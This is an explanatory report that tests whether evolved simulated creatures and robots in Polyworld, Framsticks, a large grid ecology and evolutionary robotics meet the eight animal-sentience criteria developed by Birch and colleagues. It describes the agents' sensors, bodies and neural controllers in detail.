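# Testing evolved digital creatures for signs of sentience with the criteria used for crabs, octopuses and insects

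## The eight criteria and what an evolved agent is

Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain, hunger or pleasure. Welfare scientists want to know which animals are sentient because people owe some consideration to an animal that can suffer. Since the early 1990s, they have listed signs to look for in creatures that cannot describe what they feel. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021), written at the London School of Economics (LSE) for the UK government, sets out eight such criteria. Parliament later recognised octopuses, crabs and their relatives as sentient in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

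An evolved agent is a simulated creature or robot steered by an artificial neural network, which a process modelled on natural selection has shaped over many generations. Computer scientists have bred such agents in Polyworld, Larry Yaeger's simulated ecology; in Framsticks, a simulator of creatures with jointed stick bodies; and in evolutionary robotics, which breeds robot controllers instead of writing them. If one of these agents speeds away from an attacker, what else would a welfare scientist need to see before taking its possible pain seriously?

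No published study appears to have applied the eight criteria to evolved agents. This report applies them to published descriptions of the agents, and neither the welfare scientists nor the programmers have endorsed its verdicts.

### Feeling and detecting

Birch and colleagues count an animal as sentient if it can have any feeling, such as pain, boredom or warmth. It does not need to reflect on its feelings or understand that other animals have them. The UK's Animal Welfare Committee has used a narrower definition, which covers only pain, distress and harm. Birch's team preferred the broader definition in 2021, but their criteria still concentrate on pain because most experiments have tested for pain and welfare law is mainly about it.

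Nociception is the detection of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli by a nervous system. Unlike pain, it need not involve any feeling. Animals detect these stimuli with receptors called nociceptors, which have high thresholds, so they respond to a hard pinch but not to a light touch. A person who touches a hot stove begins to pull their hand back by reflex before feeling pain, so the pain cannot have caused the withdrawal. A severed octopus arm will also pull away from a pinch.

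Researchers distinguish the sensory aspect of human pain (there is damage to the hand) from its affective aspect (it is horrible). People take morphine to relieve the affective aspect, which is also the main source of ethical concern. Nociception could supply the sensory aspect without the affective one.

Nobody can observe someone else's feelings directly. With other people, the best evidence is what they report. With other mammals, it is how closely their brains resemble human brains, especially in the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of tissue that neuroscientists link closely to human experience. Birds lack a neocortex but have a structure with similar patterns of connection. This comparison does not work for octopuses and crabs, because more than 500 million years of evolution separate them from humans and even the basic plan of their brains is different. Birch and colleagues do not treat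 this difference as evidence against sentience, since an octopus's eye is also organised differently from a mammal's, and octopuses can see.

The alternative is to ask what feelings might do for an animal and then look for signs of that. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the framework, suggests that sentience may combine information from the whole nervous system into a single evaluation. It may also provide a common currency, an internal scale for comparing different goods and harms, such as a meal and a sting. An evolved agent shares no ancestor with any animal, so we can't argue from common descent and must rely almost entirely on this kind of reasoning about function.

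### What the 2021 team changed

The eight criteria revise a list of seven that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics produced in 1991, which later writers cite as Smith and Boyd. A European food-safety panel applied the seven in 2005, in a report that shaped the EU's 2010 directive on animal experiments. Three of them concerned receptors for harm, higher brain centres and the pathways between them. Two concerned opioid receptors and painkillers. The last two were behavioural. An animal should respond to a painful stimulus in a way functionally similar to the human response, and it should keep responding, resist a repeat of the procedure, and be able to link painful events with neutral ones.

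Birch and colleagues found the working party's criteria on brains and chemistry too narrow and its criteria on behaviour too easy to meet. The working party had vertebrates in mind, so it singled out opioids and structures like the cerebral cortex, although an invertebrate might regulate pain with different chemicals. A bare reflex counts as "functionally similar" to a human's response to a hot stove, because the human's first response is also a bare reflex. An animal may also shrink from a second round of a painful procedure through sensitisation alone, which is a stronger response after repeated or intense stimulation, without any learned association. Even jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, show sensitisation.

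So the team merged the two chemical entries into one, replaced "higher" brain regions with integrative ones, and wrote four stricter tests of behaviour in place of the two loose ones. In plain words, the criteria are:

1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. Its brain has regions that can combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Chemicals that act on the nervous system change its response to harm in the way one would expect if they changed its pain or distress. The chemicals may be its own neurotransmitters or drugs such as painkillers, local anaesthetics and anti-anxiety medicines.
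5. It makes motivational trade-offs: it weighs the cost of a harmful stimulus against the value of a reward, flexibly enough to indicate a common currency.
6. It shows flexible self-protection: it guards, tends or rubs an injured part in a way that depends on where the injury is.
7. It learns to associate a harmful stimulus with a neutral one, or learns new ways of avoiding harm from their results.
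8. When injured, it shows that it values a painkiller or anaesthetic. It may learn to dose itself, learn to prefer the place where the drug is available, or put the drug ahead of other needs such as food.

### Why these eight

Criterion 1 is the weakest, since an animal with no feelings could have nociceptors. Crump and colleagues keep it because nociceptors slightly raise the probability of pain, much as eyes raise the probability of conscious vision. Criterion 2 requires brain regions that integrate information from many sources. Consciousness researchers mostly agree that the regions that matter for sentience in humans and other mammals do this, though they dispute which regions those are. Criterion 3 requires a connection between the nociceptors and the integrating regions, because an animal could have both without one, and harm signals that stay in a limb can drive little more than a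 reflex.

Criterion 4 relies on what painkillers do for people. If a drug that relieves human pain also stops an injured animal from tending its wound, pain becomes a better explanation of the tending. Crump and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. A local anaesthetic may only silence the nociceptors, in which case its effect may not distinguish pain from nociception, though a drug that works in both humans and another animal could still be some evidence that the two share pain mechanisms. A sedative would reduce wound-tending along with everything else the animal does, so the effect has to be specific to the response to harm. Drugs that act through the integrative brain regions are better evidence.

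Criterion 5 rests on the idea that a simple reflex should give the same response to the same stimulus every time. If a hungry animal puts up with a shock that a well-fed one would flee, something more than a simple reflex is involved. But the extra mechanism could be quite simple. Sea anemones have reflexes that a second stimulus can inhibit, and hunger can dull the detection of a threat without the animal weighing the threat against a reward. The criterion requires choices that shift as the strength of the threat and the value of the reward change. "Flexible" here means only that the animal can respond to the same harm in different ways depending on its situation, not that it plans ahead or reflects.

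Criterion 6 requires protective behaviour directed at the site of an injury, which suggests that the animal's nervous system represents where the damage is. A general state of alarm is not enough. Squid become more reactive all over after a minor injury, but researchers have not seen them tend the wound, whereas octopuses will wrap neighbouring arms around a damaged one.

Criterion 7 requires associative learning, a change in behaviour within an individual's lifetime that results from the pairing of two events, or of an action and its result. Sensitisation and habituation (the fading of a response to a recurring stimulus) do not count, because neither needs an association between two things. Even associative learning is imperfect evidence of sentience. People appear to form simple associations unconsciously, and Crump and colleagues cite findings that a rat's spinal cord, disconnected from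 the brain, can learn simple associations and make simple trade-offs.

Some forms of learning seem more closely tied to conscious experience in humans. They include learning from the consequences of one's own actions, learning that a rule has reversed, and learning to connect a signal with a harm that comes only after a gap. *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, a manuscript by Schnell, Browning and colleagues that updates the 2021 review, therefore tightens the criterion to "sophisticated associative learning". Learning to connect a single signal with a harm that overlaps it in time no longer satisfies the criterion.

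Birch and colleagues treat criterion 8 as compelling on its own. An animal that seeks out an anaesthetic when injured, and ignores it otherwise, seems to want something to stop. If the drug works at the wound, we can safely conclude only that the animal is motivated to end the signal. A drug that works on brain areas involved in pain gives a better case that the animal is motivated to end the feeling.

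The team that developed the criteria says that no single one proves sentience. The eight may not be fully independent either. In the foreword to the 2021 review, Nicola Clayton, a comparative psychologist at Cambridge, asked whether some of them tend to go together. She gave criteria 4 and 8 as an example, since both depend on responses to painkillers. The team also left out one popular candidate, physiological stress, because stress and pain can each occur without the other. That omission matters for evolved agents, because a falling energy variable could easily be mistaken for a stress response.

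As for where the bar sits, laboratory rats meet all eight criteria. Jellyfish and sea anemones do not convincingly meet any.

### Confidence levels and grading bands

For each criterion the assessors state how confident they are. The 2021 results tables use five levels. Very high confidence means that the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and high confidence that the assessors are convinced although some reasonable doubt remains. Medium marks worries about the reliability of the evidence. Low means that there is little evidence in either direction, and very low that the evidence is seriously inadequate. (The team defined a sixth level, no confidence, and never had reason to use it.)

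People misread the lower confidence levels. Low confidence that a crab meets criterion 5 means that the evidence is thin, poor or both, not that the crab probably fails. This confusion came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barrett, Chittka and colleagues had summarised a review of insect pain and a reader asked what the table would look like for rocks. Meghan Barrett replied that really good evidence of rocks failing all eight criteria would produce a full row of very high confidence, because the level describes confidence in the verdict, whether that is a pass or a fail. The captions in Birch and colleagues define the levels differently, as confidence that the animal satisfies the criterion.

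The two readings give the same table for the animals in these reviews, because the reviewers found no clear failures, but they would give different tables for evolved agents. Barrett mentioned the roundworm *C. elegans*, which one philosopher has argued fails criterion 2. Biologists have mapped the connections among all 302 of the worm's neurons, so that failure would be a finding rather than a gap in the evidence. Anyone who runs an evolved agent can get the equivalent map without extra work, so a tester can often show that something is absent. To separate absence from ignorance, each criterion gets one of four verdicts for an agent: met, untested, shown absent, or undefined (the criterion has no clear meaning in software).

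To reach an overall judgement, Birch and colleagues count how many of the eight criteria they have high or very high confidence that an animal meets.

| Criteria met | Evidence of sentience | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong | Protect the animals; no urgent need for more research on sentience |
| 5–6 | Strong | Regard them as sentient in welfare law; more research advisable if gaps remain |
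| 3–4 | Substantial | Protection may still be reasonable, for example for close relatives of better-studied animals |
| 2 | Some | Do not rule sentience out |
| 0–1 | Unknown or unlikely | Unknown if the other criteria are uncertain; unlikely if good studies show them absent |

The count treats the criteria as equal, though Birch et al. (2021) acknowledge that they are not. They considered numerical weights but decided that any weights would be partly arbitrary, so the bands remain a rule of thumb. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb, Schnell and colleagues, 2025) defends the framework as a threshold for deciding when precaution may be warranted, and suggests revisions that would reduce false positives. Such a threshold can be sensible policy even if many of the animals above it feel nothing.

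### The animal scores

In the 2021 assessment, octopuses met seven of the eight criteria and true crabs met five. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), the published version of the update, lowers octopuses to six and also puts cuttlefish at six. In *Can insects feel pain?*, Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) applied the same criteria to six insect orders and found that adults of two orders met six.

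| Group | Criteria met, of 8 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 in 2021, 6 in 2026 | Birch and colleagues; *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* |
| Cuttlefish | 4 in 2021, 6 in 2026 | the same two |
| Squid | 4 in 2021, 5 in 2026 | the same two |
| Nautiluses | 1 in both years | the same two |
| True crabs | 5 | Birch and colleagues |
| Lobsters and crayfish (Astacidea) | 3 | Birch and colleagues |
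| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Birch and colleagues |
| Adult flies and mosquitoes | 6 | Gibbons and colleagues |
| Adult cockroaches and termites | 6 | Gibbons and colleagues |
| Adults of three other insect orders, including bees and butterflies | 3–4 | Gibbons and colleagues |

Scores on these criteria depend on the amount and quality of research, so a lower score doesn't mean that an animal is less sentient. Between 2021 and 2026, the octopus dropped to medium confidence on criterion 8 because Schnell and colleagues found that the one experiment behind its pass lacked a necessary control group. Cuttlefish rose by two, on criteria 4 and 6, mainly because of a single study from 2022. Penaeid shrimps score lowest among the crustaceans largely because hardly anyone has studied them. Flies score higher than crabs, but nobody has shown that flies feel more.

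The meaning of the labels also varies a little. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* describes the evidence for squid as "substantial" with five criteria met, but under the 2021 bands it would have been "strong".

### How an agent comes to flee

A neural controller is the artificial neural network that turns an agent's sensor readings into its actions. At each tick of the simulation the program feeds the network some numbers, for instance how bright the view ahead is, how much energy the agent has left, and whether something has just struck it. Each artificial neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into a fixed range with an S-shaped curve. For two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, the output is

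*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights, *b* is the bias and *f* is the curve. The output then goes to other neurons or sets an action, such as how fast the agent moves.

In the simplest case, a single neuron controls speed and a single input measures damage on a scale from 0 to 1. An input that signals damage or threatened damage is called a noxious signal, and it is the agent's nearest counterpart to the firing of a nociceptor. The neuron multiplies the input by a weight of 3, adds a bias of −1, and passes the sum through the standard logistic curve *f*, which runs from 0 to 1. With no damage, the output is 0.27 and the agent moves slowly. With damage of 0.8, the sum is 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4, so the output rises to 0.80 and the agent moves fast. An onlooker would see a creature flee its attacker, but the entire mechanism is one multiplication, one subtraction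 and a curve. It is like the reflex that pulls a person's hand off a hot stove, without the person. Flight by itself therefore could not persuade a welfare scientist of anything beyond nociception.

An evolutionary algorithm can find numbers such as the 3 and the −1 without a programmer choosing them, using a loop that imitates natural selection. Every agent has a genome, a string of numbers or symbols from which the program builds its controller and sometimes its body. In a typical run, the first genomes are random and most agents perform badly, but some do better than others and leave more offspring (selection). Depending on the system, these are the agents that score well on a formula the researcher wrote, called the fitness function, or those that survive long enough in the simulated world to find mates. The program copies the parents' genomes into the offspring, often mixing two (inheritance),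 and makes small random changes as it copies (variation). It repeats this loop for hundreds or thousands of generations.

Suppose the weight between damage and speed starts out positive in half the population and negative in the other half. An agent with a weight of −3 slows down when something bites it, and it seldom lives to breed. Agents with positive weights escape more often and leave more copies of their genomes, until nearly every newborn agent speeds up the first time it is bitten. The population has changed a great deal without any individual learning anything.

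To learn within its lifetime, an agent needs an extra mechanism, usually a rule that alters its weights while it is running. A common choice is Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. In its simplest form, the change in a weight is Δ*w* = *ηxy*, where *x* and *y* are the activities of the two neurons and *η*, the learning rate, controls how fast the weight changes. In a world where attackers are red, an agent with this rule may start out indifferent to red. Each time a red neighbour bites it, the neuron for red and the neuron for flight are active together and the connection between them strengthens, until the sight of red alone makes the agent flee. Offspring usually inherit the genome but not the altered weights, so they start out indifferent again. Evolution can still shape the rule, for instance by adjusting *η*.

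Only changes during an agent's lifetime are relevant to criterion 7. An agent whose ancestors lived among red attackers for ten thousand generations may avoid red expertly from its first moment, but that avoidance is an inherited reflex. A tester cannot distinguish inherited from learned avoidance using only a recording of a mature agent, and has to know how that agent behaved before it was first bitten. Even the Hebbian agent would satisfy only the 2021 wording, because it sees red as it is bitten, and Schnell and colleagues no longer accept a simple overlap between the two.

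A learning rule is not strictly necessary for learning, either. If a network's connections form loops, activity can circulate from one tick to the next, so the agent's response to the same sight can depend on what happened to it earlier, even though its weights have not changed. An experiment is therefore needed to find out whether an agent without a learning rule can learn.

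## Describing the agents: sensors, bodies and brains in Polyworld, Framsticks and evolved robots

A simulated agent has only the sensors, body parts and actions that a programmer supplied or that evolution assembled from the programmer's components. Several of the eight criteria depend on these features. An agent with no separate body parts, for example, cannot guard an injured one as a crab can. So a tester has to begin by listing what the agent can sense, how it can be damaged and what it can do.

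A list of an agent's sensors, body parts and brain structures applies to only one version of the software, and sometimes to only one creature. Researchers have run Polyworld with different sensors and learning rules over the years, and in Framsticks the sensors evolve.

### Polyworld: one body, two energy stores

Larry Yaeger wrote Polyworld while working at Apple Computer. His paper *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994) describes a flat world, sometimes divided by barriers, where food grows and agents eat, mate, fight and die. An agent's genes set its size, strength and top speed. Its body is a single simple shape without limbs or organs.

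The agent's largest input is vision. At every time-step the program draws the scene from the agent's position, keeps one row of pixels from just above the middle of the picture, and blends it down to typically between 1 and 16 values each for red, green and blue, depending on the genes. The other two inputs are the agent's current level of health-energy, which attacks reduce, and a random number.

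Seven output neurons each control one action: eating, mating, fighting, moving forward, turning, focusing or lighting. Focusing widens or narrows the field of view, usually between 20 and 120 degrees, and lighting changes the brightness of a patch on the front of the body. An agent eats by overlapping a piece of food while its eating neuron is active enough. Mating requires two overlapping agents whose mating neurons are both active. Only the attacker's fighting neuron has to be active for an attack.

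In Polyworld, the fighting neuron also sets how red the agent looks, and the mating neuron sets how blue. An agent therefore looks redder to its neighbours the harder it fights, which is why the attackers in the earlier example of Hebbian learning were red.

Each agent has two stores of energy, health-energy and food-value-energy. Eating refills both, and every action drains both, as does running the neural network. Being attacked drains only health-energy. When health-energy reaches zero, the agent dies and its body becomes food containing its remaining food-value-energy. Yaeger separated the two so that a predator could kill its prey and still have something to eat.

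Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, a doctoral thesis from Indiana University, writes out the victim's loss in full:

loss = *k* × *f* × *h* × *s* × [1 + *z*(*m* − 1)]

Here *f* is the activity of the attacker's fighting neuron, *h* its health-energy as a fraction of the maximum, *s* its strength, and *z* its size on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter sets *k*, which scales all damage, and *m*, the greatest advantage that size can give. The victim's own body does not affect the damage. If *m* is 2, an attacker with *z* = 1, *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.8 does 1.6*k* of damage at full health and 0.8*k* at half health. Fighting back therefore gives a victim some protection, because it lowers the attacker's health-energy and weakens its next attack.

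The agent has no sensor for touch or attacks. It does sense its health-energy, but this also falls when it runs, turns or goes without food. If the reading drops from 0.60 to 0.55, the network receives 0.55 whether the cause was a bite or a long chase. Food-value-energy would distinguish the two, since a bite doesn't reduce it, but the agent can't sense it. To tell a bite from fatigue, a network would have to compare the new reading with an earlier one, or combine it with the sight of something red.

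### How Polyworld's genes build a network

Early versions of Polyworld gave every connection in a neural network its own gene, so a network of 200 neurons needed 40,000 genes. Yaeger replaced this with a scheme that describes groups of neurons. The genome sets the number of internal groups, typically one to five, and the number of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in each. (Excitatory neurons raise the activity of the neurons they connect to, and inhibitory neurons lower it.) For each pair of groups, further genes set how dense the connections are, how orderly they are, and how quickly learning changes them.

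With a density of 0.5, a group of 8 excitatory neurons makes 0.5 × 8 × 10 = 40 connections with a group of 10. If the gene for disorder is at 0, neighbouring neurons in one group connect to neighbouring neurons in the other, so a group can hold a rough map of the visual strip. At 1, the connections are random. In this way, 2,146 genes can specify a network of up to 185 neurons.

The program draws each connection's weight at random instead of reading it from a gene, then runs the unborn agent's network on visual noise while a Hebbian rule adjusts the weights. Two agents with the same genome can therefore have different weights at birth. A tester who wants identical agents for a treatment group and a control group has to copy the weights as well as the genes.

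After birth, each neuron works much like the one in the earlier example of flight:

*x*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ

*a*ᵢ(next step) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*αx*ᵢ))

Here *a*ⱼ is the activity of each neuron that feeds neuron *i*, *s*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection, and *α* sets the steepness of the logistic curve. The bias counts as a connection from a neuron that is always fully active. Because each new activity depends on activities from the step before, a signal takes one time-step to cross each connection. If the signal of a drop in health-energy passes through one internal neuron, it changes the agent's speed two steps later. The internal groups can connect back to themselves and to each other, and the Hebbian rule keeps changing the weights throughout the agent's life.

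The larger runs in 1994 had over 300 agents with up to about 200 neurons each. One time-step took about 13 seconds on a graphics workstation, and an average agent lived for 500 steps.

Most founding populations in Polyworld cannot sustain themselves, so the program adds agents by breeding those that score best on a temporary formula. The formula rewards eating, mating, moving, living out a full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve. Once births keep pace with deaths, the program stops using the formula, and selection depends only on survival and reproduction. Some populations never need the formula, while Yaeger counted runs that always depended on it as failures.

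### What changed in later versions

Yaeger moved to Indiana University and, according to Polyworld's website, released a modernised, open-source version in December 2004. Polyworld had many optional features by the time of Williams's thesis, which uses two quite different set-ups.

The first, called Legacy, follows the settings of earlier studies. It starts with 180 genetically identical agents whose genes a programmer chose. Their networks have no internal neurons, and their inputs connect to their outputs so that they tend to mate constantly, approach green things and avoid red ones. Williams describes the avoidance of red as "fleeing attack". An agent that flees a red neighbour ten thousand steps into a Legacy run may do so because of selection, or it may have inherited the programmer's wiring, which selection left alone. Anyone testing for evolved responses to harm therefore has to compare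 it with the founders.

The second set-up, which Williams calls modern, removes that wiring. The founders keep only general tendencies to eat, mate, move and turn. They have two new inputs, one for their own speed and one for how soon they can mate again. Lighting is off, and two opposed neurons control turning instead of one. All agents have the same size, strength and top speed, so only their networks evolve. An agent's green colouring now shows how much food energy it contains, so a well-fed agent looks rather like food.

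The most important change for the eight criteria is that in the modern runs the Hebbian rule operates only before birth, and the weights then stay fixed for life. Williams did this partly because networks that never stop changing are hard to analyse. The 1994 agents and those in the Legacy runs therefore learn, but the modern ones do not, unless activity circulating in their networks lets them learn without weight changes.

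One of the modern environments also adds poison, which appears as red items among scattered patches of green food and reduces the energy of any agent that eats it. At full strength, a single item can kill an agent in perfect health. Populations there evolved to steer around the poison or to hold back from eating when it was in view. Poison and fighting agents are both red, so an agent that avoids one of them may be responding to the colour they share.

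Polyworld also has a setting that makes fights harmless. A tester could expose one group of agents to a red, attacking neighbour with this setting on and another group with it off, and so separate the effect of seeing an attack from the effect of losing health-energy.

### Sixty thousand agents on a grid

Polyworld's populations are small by current standards. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, ran worlds of up to about a million grid cells with more than 60,000 agents, each with its own evolved network. The agents must collect water, energy and biomass. They have no goal or fitness formula, and one with enough of each resource can produce a mutated copy of itself.

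These agents sense their own condition through an internal sensor for their age, health points and the resources they carry. Another sensor detects resources in their own cell. In some runs the agents also have a compass, and in some they can see the 7 × 7 cells around them. They can rest, move forward, turn left or right, eat each of the three resources, reproduce and, where the experimenters allow it, attack.

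The paper is less clear about whether an agent ever senses an injury from another agent, because it describes attacks in two ways. In one passage an attack reduces the target's health points, and in another it kills every agent in the 3 × 3 square in front of the attacker. If the second description is right, no victim survives to respond, and an agent's health reading falls only from thirst, hunger or old age. The experimental code is public, so a tester could find out which is right by reading it or by placing two agents side by side.

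The networks have between 10,000 and 25,000 adjustable numbers, far more than the number of genes in Yaeger's example. But they have no memory, because signals pass from input to output without loops and these numbers don't change after birth. The same readings therefore always give the same probabilities of each action, and the only trace an injury can leave is a lower health reading.

The experiments dealt more with foraging than with harm. On a beach map of 256 × 256 cells, agents with a compass learned over generations to walk inland for biomass and return to the water in all four runs. Without a compass, all four populations died out. On the smallest maps, even populations with a compass usually went extinct. In ocean worlds that allowed attacks, agents with vision attacked fairly rarely but killed in about 75% of attempts, and their populations were larger and steadier than those of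 blind agents. Evolution at this scale can therefore produce predators, but no one has yet examined how the prey it produces respond to wounds.

### Framsticks: bodies that can break

Framsticks creatures, unlike Polyworld's, have bodies with distinct parts. Komosinski and Ulatowski, who created the software, describe a body in *Framsticks* (2009) as parts connected by joints, which the program usually draws as sticks. Each part or joint can have its own mass, stiffness, durability and other properties. In one of the genetic encodings, the letter X stands for a stick and brackets mark a branching point, so XXX(XX,X(X,X)) describes a trunk of three sticks that forks into an unbranched limb and a forked one. Neurons, sensors and muscles attach to particular sticks.

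A Framsticks creature acts through its muscles, which bend or rotate one stick relative to the next. To run away, it needs a network that coordinates several muscles, whereas a Polyworld agent needs only to raise the output of one neuron. The creatures have three basic types of receptor, for touch, smell and balance. Adamatzky (2000) describes their signals in *Framsticks*, a review of an early version. The balance receptor responds when its stick tilts away from the horizontal. The smell receptor responds to food and to other creatures without distinguishing between them. The touch receptor gives a steady negative value when nothing touches it, a value near zero at first contact, and a positive value as the pressure grows.

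Of the three sensors, touch comes closest to detecting harm, and because a touch sensor sits on one stick, its signal comes from a known place on the body. But it measures pressure, so a stick bearing the creature's own weight could give the same reading as one that an attacker is crushing. Komosinski and Ulatowski also list an energy meter, a water detector and a simple eye among the available receptors. A creature with the energy meter can sense its reserves much as a Polyworld agent does. According to Adamatzky, a creature spends energy even when idle and dies when its energy runs out.

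Damage can also be structural. Adamatzky reports that collisions between Framsticks creatures may destroy some of their sticks. One scene in *Graphics*, the Framsticks picture gallery, shows a small creature called Antelope running into a large one called Spider. In the next picture, the Spider lies in pieces and the Antelope is feeding on the remains. The Spider is dead by then, so the pictures don't show how a creature would behave after losing one limb. Because the descriptions of breakage are old and the software offers several kinds of physics, a tester should first stage a collision and confirm that something breaks.

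None of the receptors in the 2009 description of Framsticks detects a broken stick, although the simulator's elastic physics engine calculates the stress on every element of the body. Users can write new receptors in the built-in scripting language, and the working part of a sample light sensor takes one line of code. A tester could probably add a stress sensor almost as easily, but it would count as evolved only once selection had connected it to the rest of the network.

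The elastic engine saves time by ignoring collisions between parts of the same creature, so a limb passes through the rest of the body. A creature simulated this way could not touch its own wound to press, rub or shield it. The slower rigid-body engine can detect such contact, so a test of wound-guarding would have to use it.

Komosinski and Ulatowski list six ready-made neuron types, including an ordinary weighted-sum neuron, a delay and a noise generator. None of them changes its connection weights during a creature's life. Networks may contain loops, and users can script their own neurons, so learning is possible in principle. In a popular demonstration called "learn food", creatures remember where they last ate and exchange the location when they collide. This is a kind of learning, but the experiment's rules describe the exchange as averaging coordinates, which is very different from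 an evolved network learning to connect a signal with harm.

### Evolved creatures and designed ones

Many of the Framsticks creatures people have seen did not evolve. According to a notice in the gallery, most of its creatures "were not evolved, but designed for presentation purposes". The download page for Framsticks, now at version 5.3, points users to example creatures, some built by people, some evolved, and some built by people and then altered by evolution. In the 2009 chapter, a group of fireflies that synchronise their flashing run on a human-designed network.

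If a designed creature shielded a broken limb, a tester would learn that the software permits such behaviour, but nothing about what selection produces, because the designer could have added the shielding deliberately. The tester therefore needs the creature's ancestry as well as its genome.

Adamatzky bred two swimmers from a single stick with no neurons, receptors or muscles. The first, which swam backwards, came after about 11,000 generations in which he sometimes picked out creatures he liked. It had 20 sticks, six neurons, a couple of muscles and one balance receptor. The second evolved without his interference and was a snake-like creature with eight sticks and nine neurons, again with no receptor except for balance. Adamatzky attributed the absence of touch and smell receptors to his selecting the fastest creatures, since speed in open water didn't require those senses.

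Neither swimmer could have detected a collision or a falling energy level, even though the software offered touch receptors. An inventory for Framsticks therefore has to be based on the individual creature, not on the software's options. Selection criteria vary just as much. In the version that Adamatzky reviewed, the user gives weights to lifespan, speed, distance covered and body size, and the program adds up the weighted scores. Other experiments use no such formula and let any creature with enough energy reproduce.

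### Robots with evolved controllers

Researchers in evolutionary robotics usually keep the body fixed and evolve the controller. The classic experiments used small wheeled robots such as the Khepera, a Swiss research robot about 5.5 centimetres across with two independently driven wheels. Its ring of infrared sensors detects nearby objects and can also measure the surrounding light. Some experiments, including a well-known study of a robot that returned to a charging area, add a floor-brightness sensor under the robot and an input for the level of a real or simulated battery.

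RoboGen, the software used in a robotics course in Lausanne, controls each robot with a neural network. Each sensor feeds an input neuron, and each output neuron drives a motor (EPFL, *Inside RoboGen*, 2024). The network can also include oscillator neurons, which produce a regular wave and receive no input. They make walking and crawling much quicker to evolve. But a motor driven only by an oscillator keeps the same rhythm whatever happens to the robot, so a tester should trace which outputs the sensors can influence.

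Researchers can evolve controllers on a real robot or in simulation. On a real robot, a computer tests each controller in turn, letting the robot drive for about a minute and recording a score, so a hundred generations can take days. Simulation is far faster, but controllers readily evolve to depend on differences between the simulated sensors and real ones, and one that works well in simulation may drive a real robot into a wall. Researchers therefore often add noise to the simulation and test the best controllers on a real robot.

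A widely used formula for obstacle avoidance shows what such a score contains:

fitness = *V* × (1 − √Δ*v*) × (1 − *i*)

*V* is the average speed of the wheels, Δ*v* is the difference between their speeds, and *i* is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot that drives straight ahead at full speed in the open scores 1, but its score falls to 0.4 if a nearby wall raises *i* to 0.6. A robot that spins on the spot scores 0.

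The robot's controller never receives the score, so the term (1 − *i*) is not a punishment that the robot feels. The computer calculates the score and uses it to decide which genomes to copy. The controller does receive the proximity readings, but these measure closeness, and a Khepera that bumps gently into a wall is not harmed. Most of these experiments do not represent damage. To run the tests for pain, a tester would have to add a damage variable, give the robot a sensor for it, and evolve the controllers again.

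Many evolved robots use a continuous-time recurrent neural network, which has loops and whose neurons change their state gradually. The state *y*ᵢ of each neuron follows the equation

*τ*ᵢ d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = −*y*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *f*(*y*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ) + *I*ᵢ

The weights *w*ᵢⱼ, the biases *b*ⱼ and the curve *f* have the same meanings as before, and *I*ᵢ is any input from a sensor. The term −*y*ᵢ pulls the state back towards zero. The time constant *τ*ᵢ, which evolution can adjust, sets how slowly the state changes.

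Suppose a momentary collision raises one neuron's state to 1. With a time constant of 2 seconds and no other input, the state falls to 0.37 after 2 seconds and 0.14 after 4. With a time constant of 0.1 seconds, it is almost zero after half a second. A robot with the slower neuron could keep backing away well after the contact ended. An observer might mistake the effect of a single number decaying at a fixed rate for lingering distress.

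Similar neurons exist on the other platforms. Polyworld has an optional type whose time constant is controlled by the genes, and the standard Framsticks neuron has settings for how quickly its state changes. A tester therefore needs to know the type of neuron as well as the wiring before interpreting any response that outlasts its cause.

### The platforms compared

The table gives the usual set-up for each platform. For Framsticks and for robots, the individual experiment can differ on almost every entry.

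| Platform | Inputs | Outputs | Body parts | Damage variable | Lifetime learning | What selection rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyworld, 1994 | Strip of colour vision, health-energy, random value | Eat, mate, fight, move, turn, focus, light | One undivided body | Health-energy | Hebbian, throughout life | Survival and reproduction, after a start-up formula |
| Polyworld, modern runs of 2019 | The same, plus speed and readiness to mate | The same, without light | One undivided body | Health-energy | Hebbian rule stops at birth | Survival and reproduction |
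| Grid ecology of Bejjani and colleagues | Own age, health and resources; resources in the same cell; compass and vision in some runs | Rest, move, eat, reproduce; attack in some runs | One undivided body | Health points | None | Survival and reproduction |
| Framsticks | Any of touch, smell, balance, energy level and others | Bending and rotating muscles | Sticks and joints | Energy; sticks that can break | None in the listed neuron types; users can script it | The user's choice, such as speed, distance, lifespan or size |
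| Wheeled robots | Proximity and light; floor brightness and battery level in some experiments | Speeds of two wheels | A fixed body that does not break | Usually none | Usually none; some experiments add a learning rule | A formula, such as fast, straight driving away from walls |

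## Testing for damage signals and central integration

Criterion 1 requires receptors that detect harm, so a tester first has to decide what counts as harm to an agent that has no tissue. The candidates are lost energy, broken parts, death and lower reproductive success.

### What harm means without tissue

Lost health-energy is the obvious sign of damage in Polyworld, but not every loss should count as harm. Running out is fatal, and smaller losses can also matter. In Williams's Legacy runs, an agent cannot mate with less than half of its full health-energy. But every action uses energy, and a Legacy parent gives between 20% and 80% of its own health-energy to each newborn. Counting every loss as harm would therefore class reproduction among the worst injuries in Polyworld.

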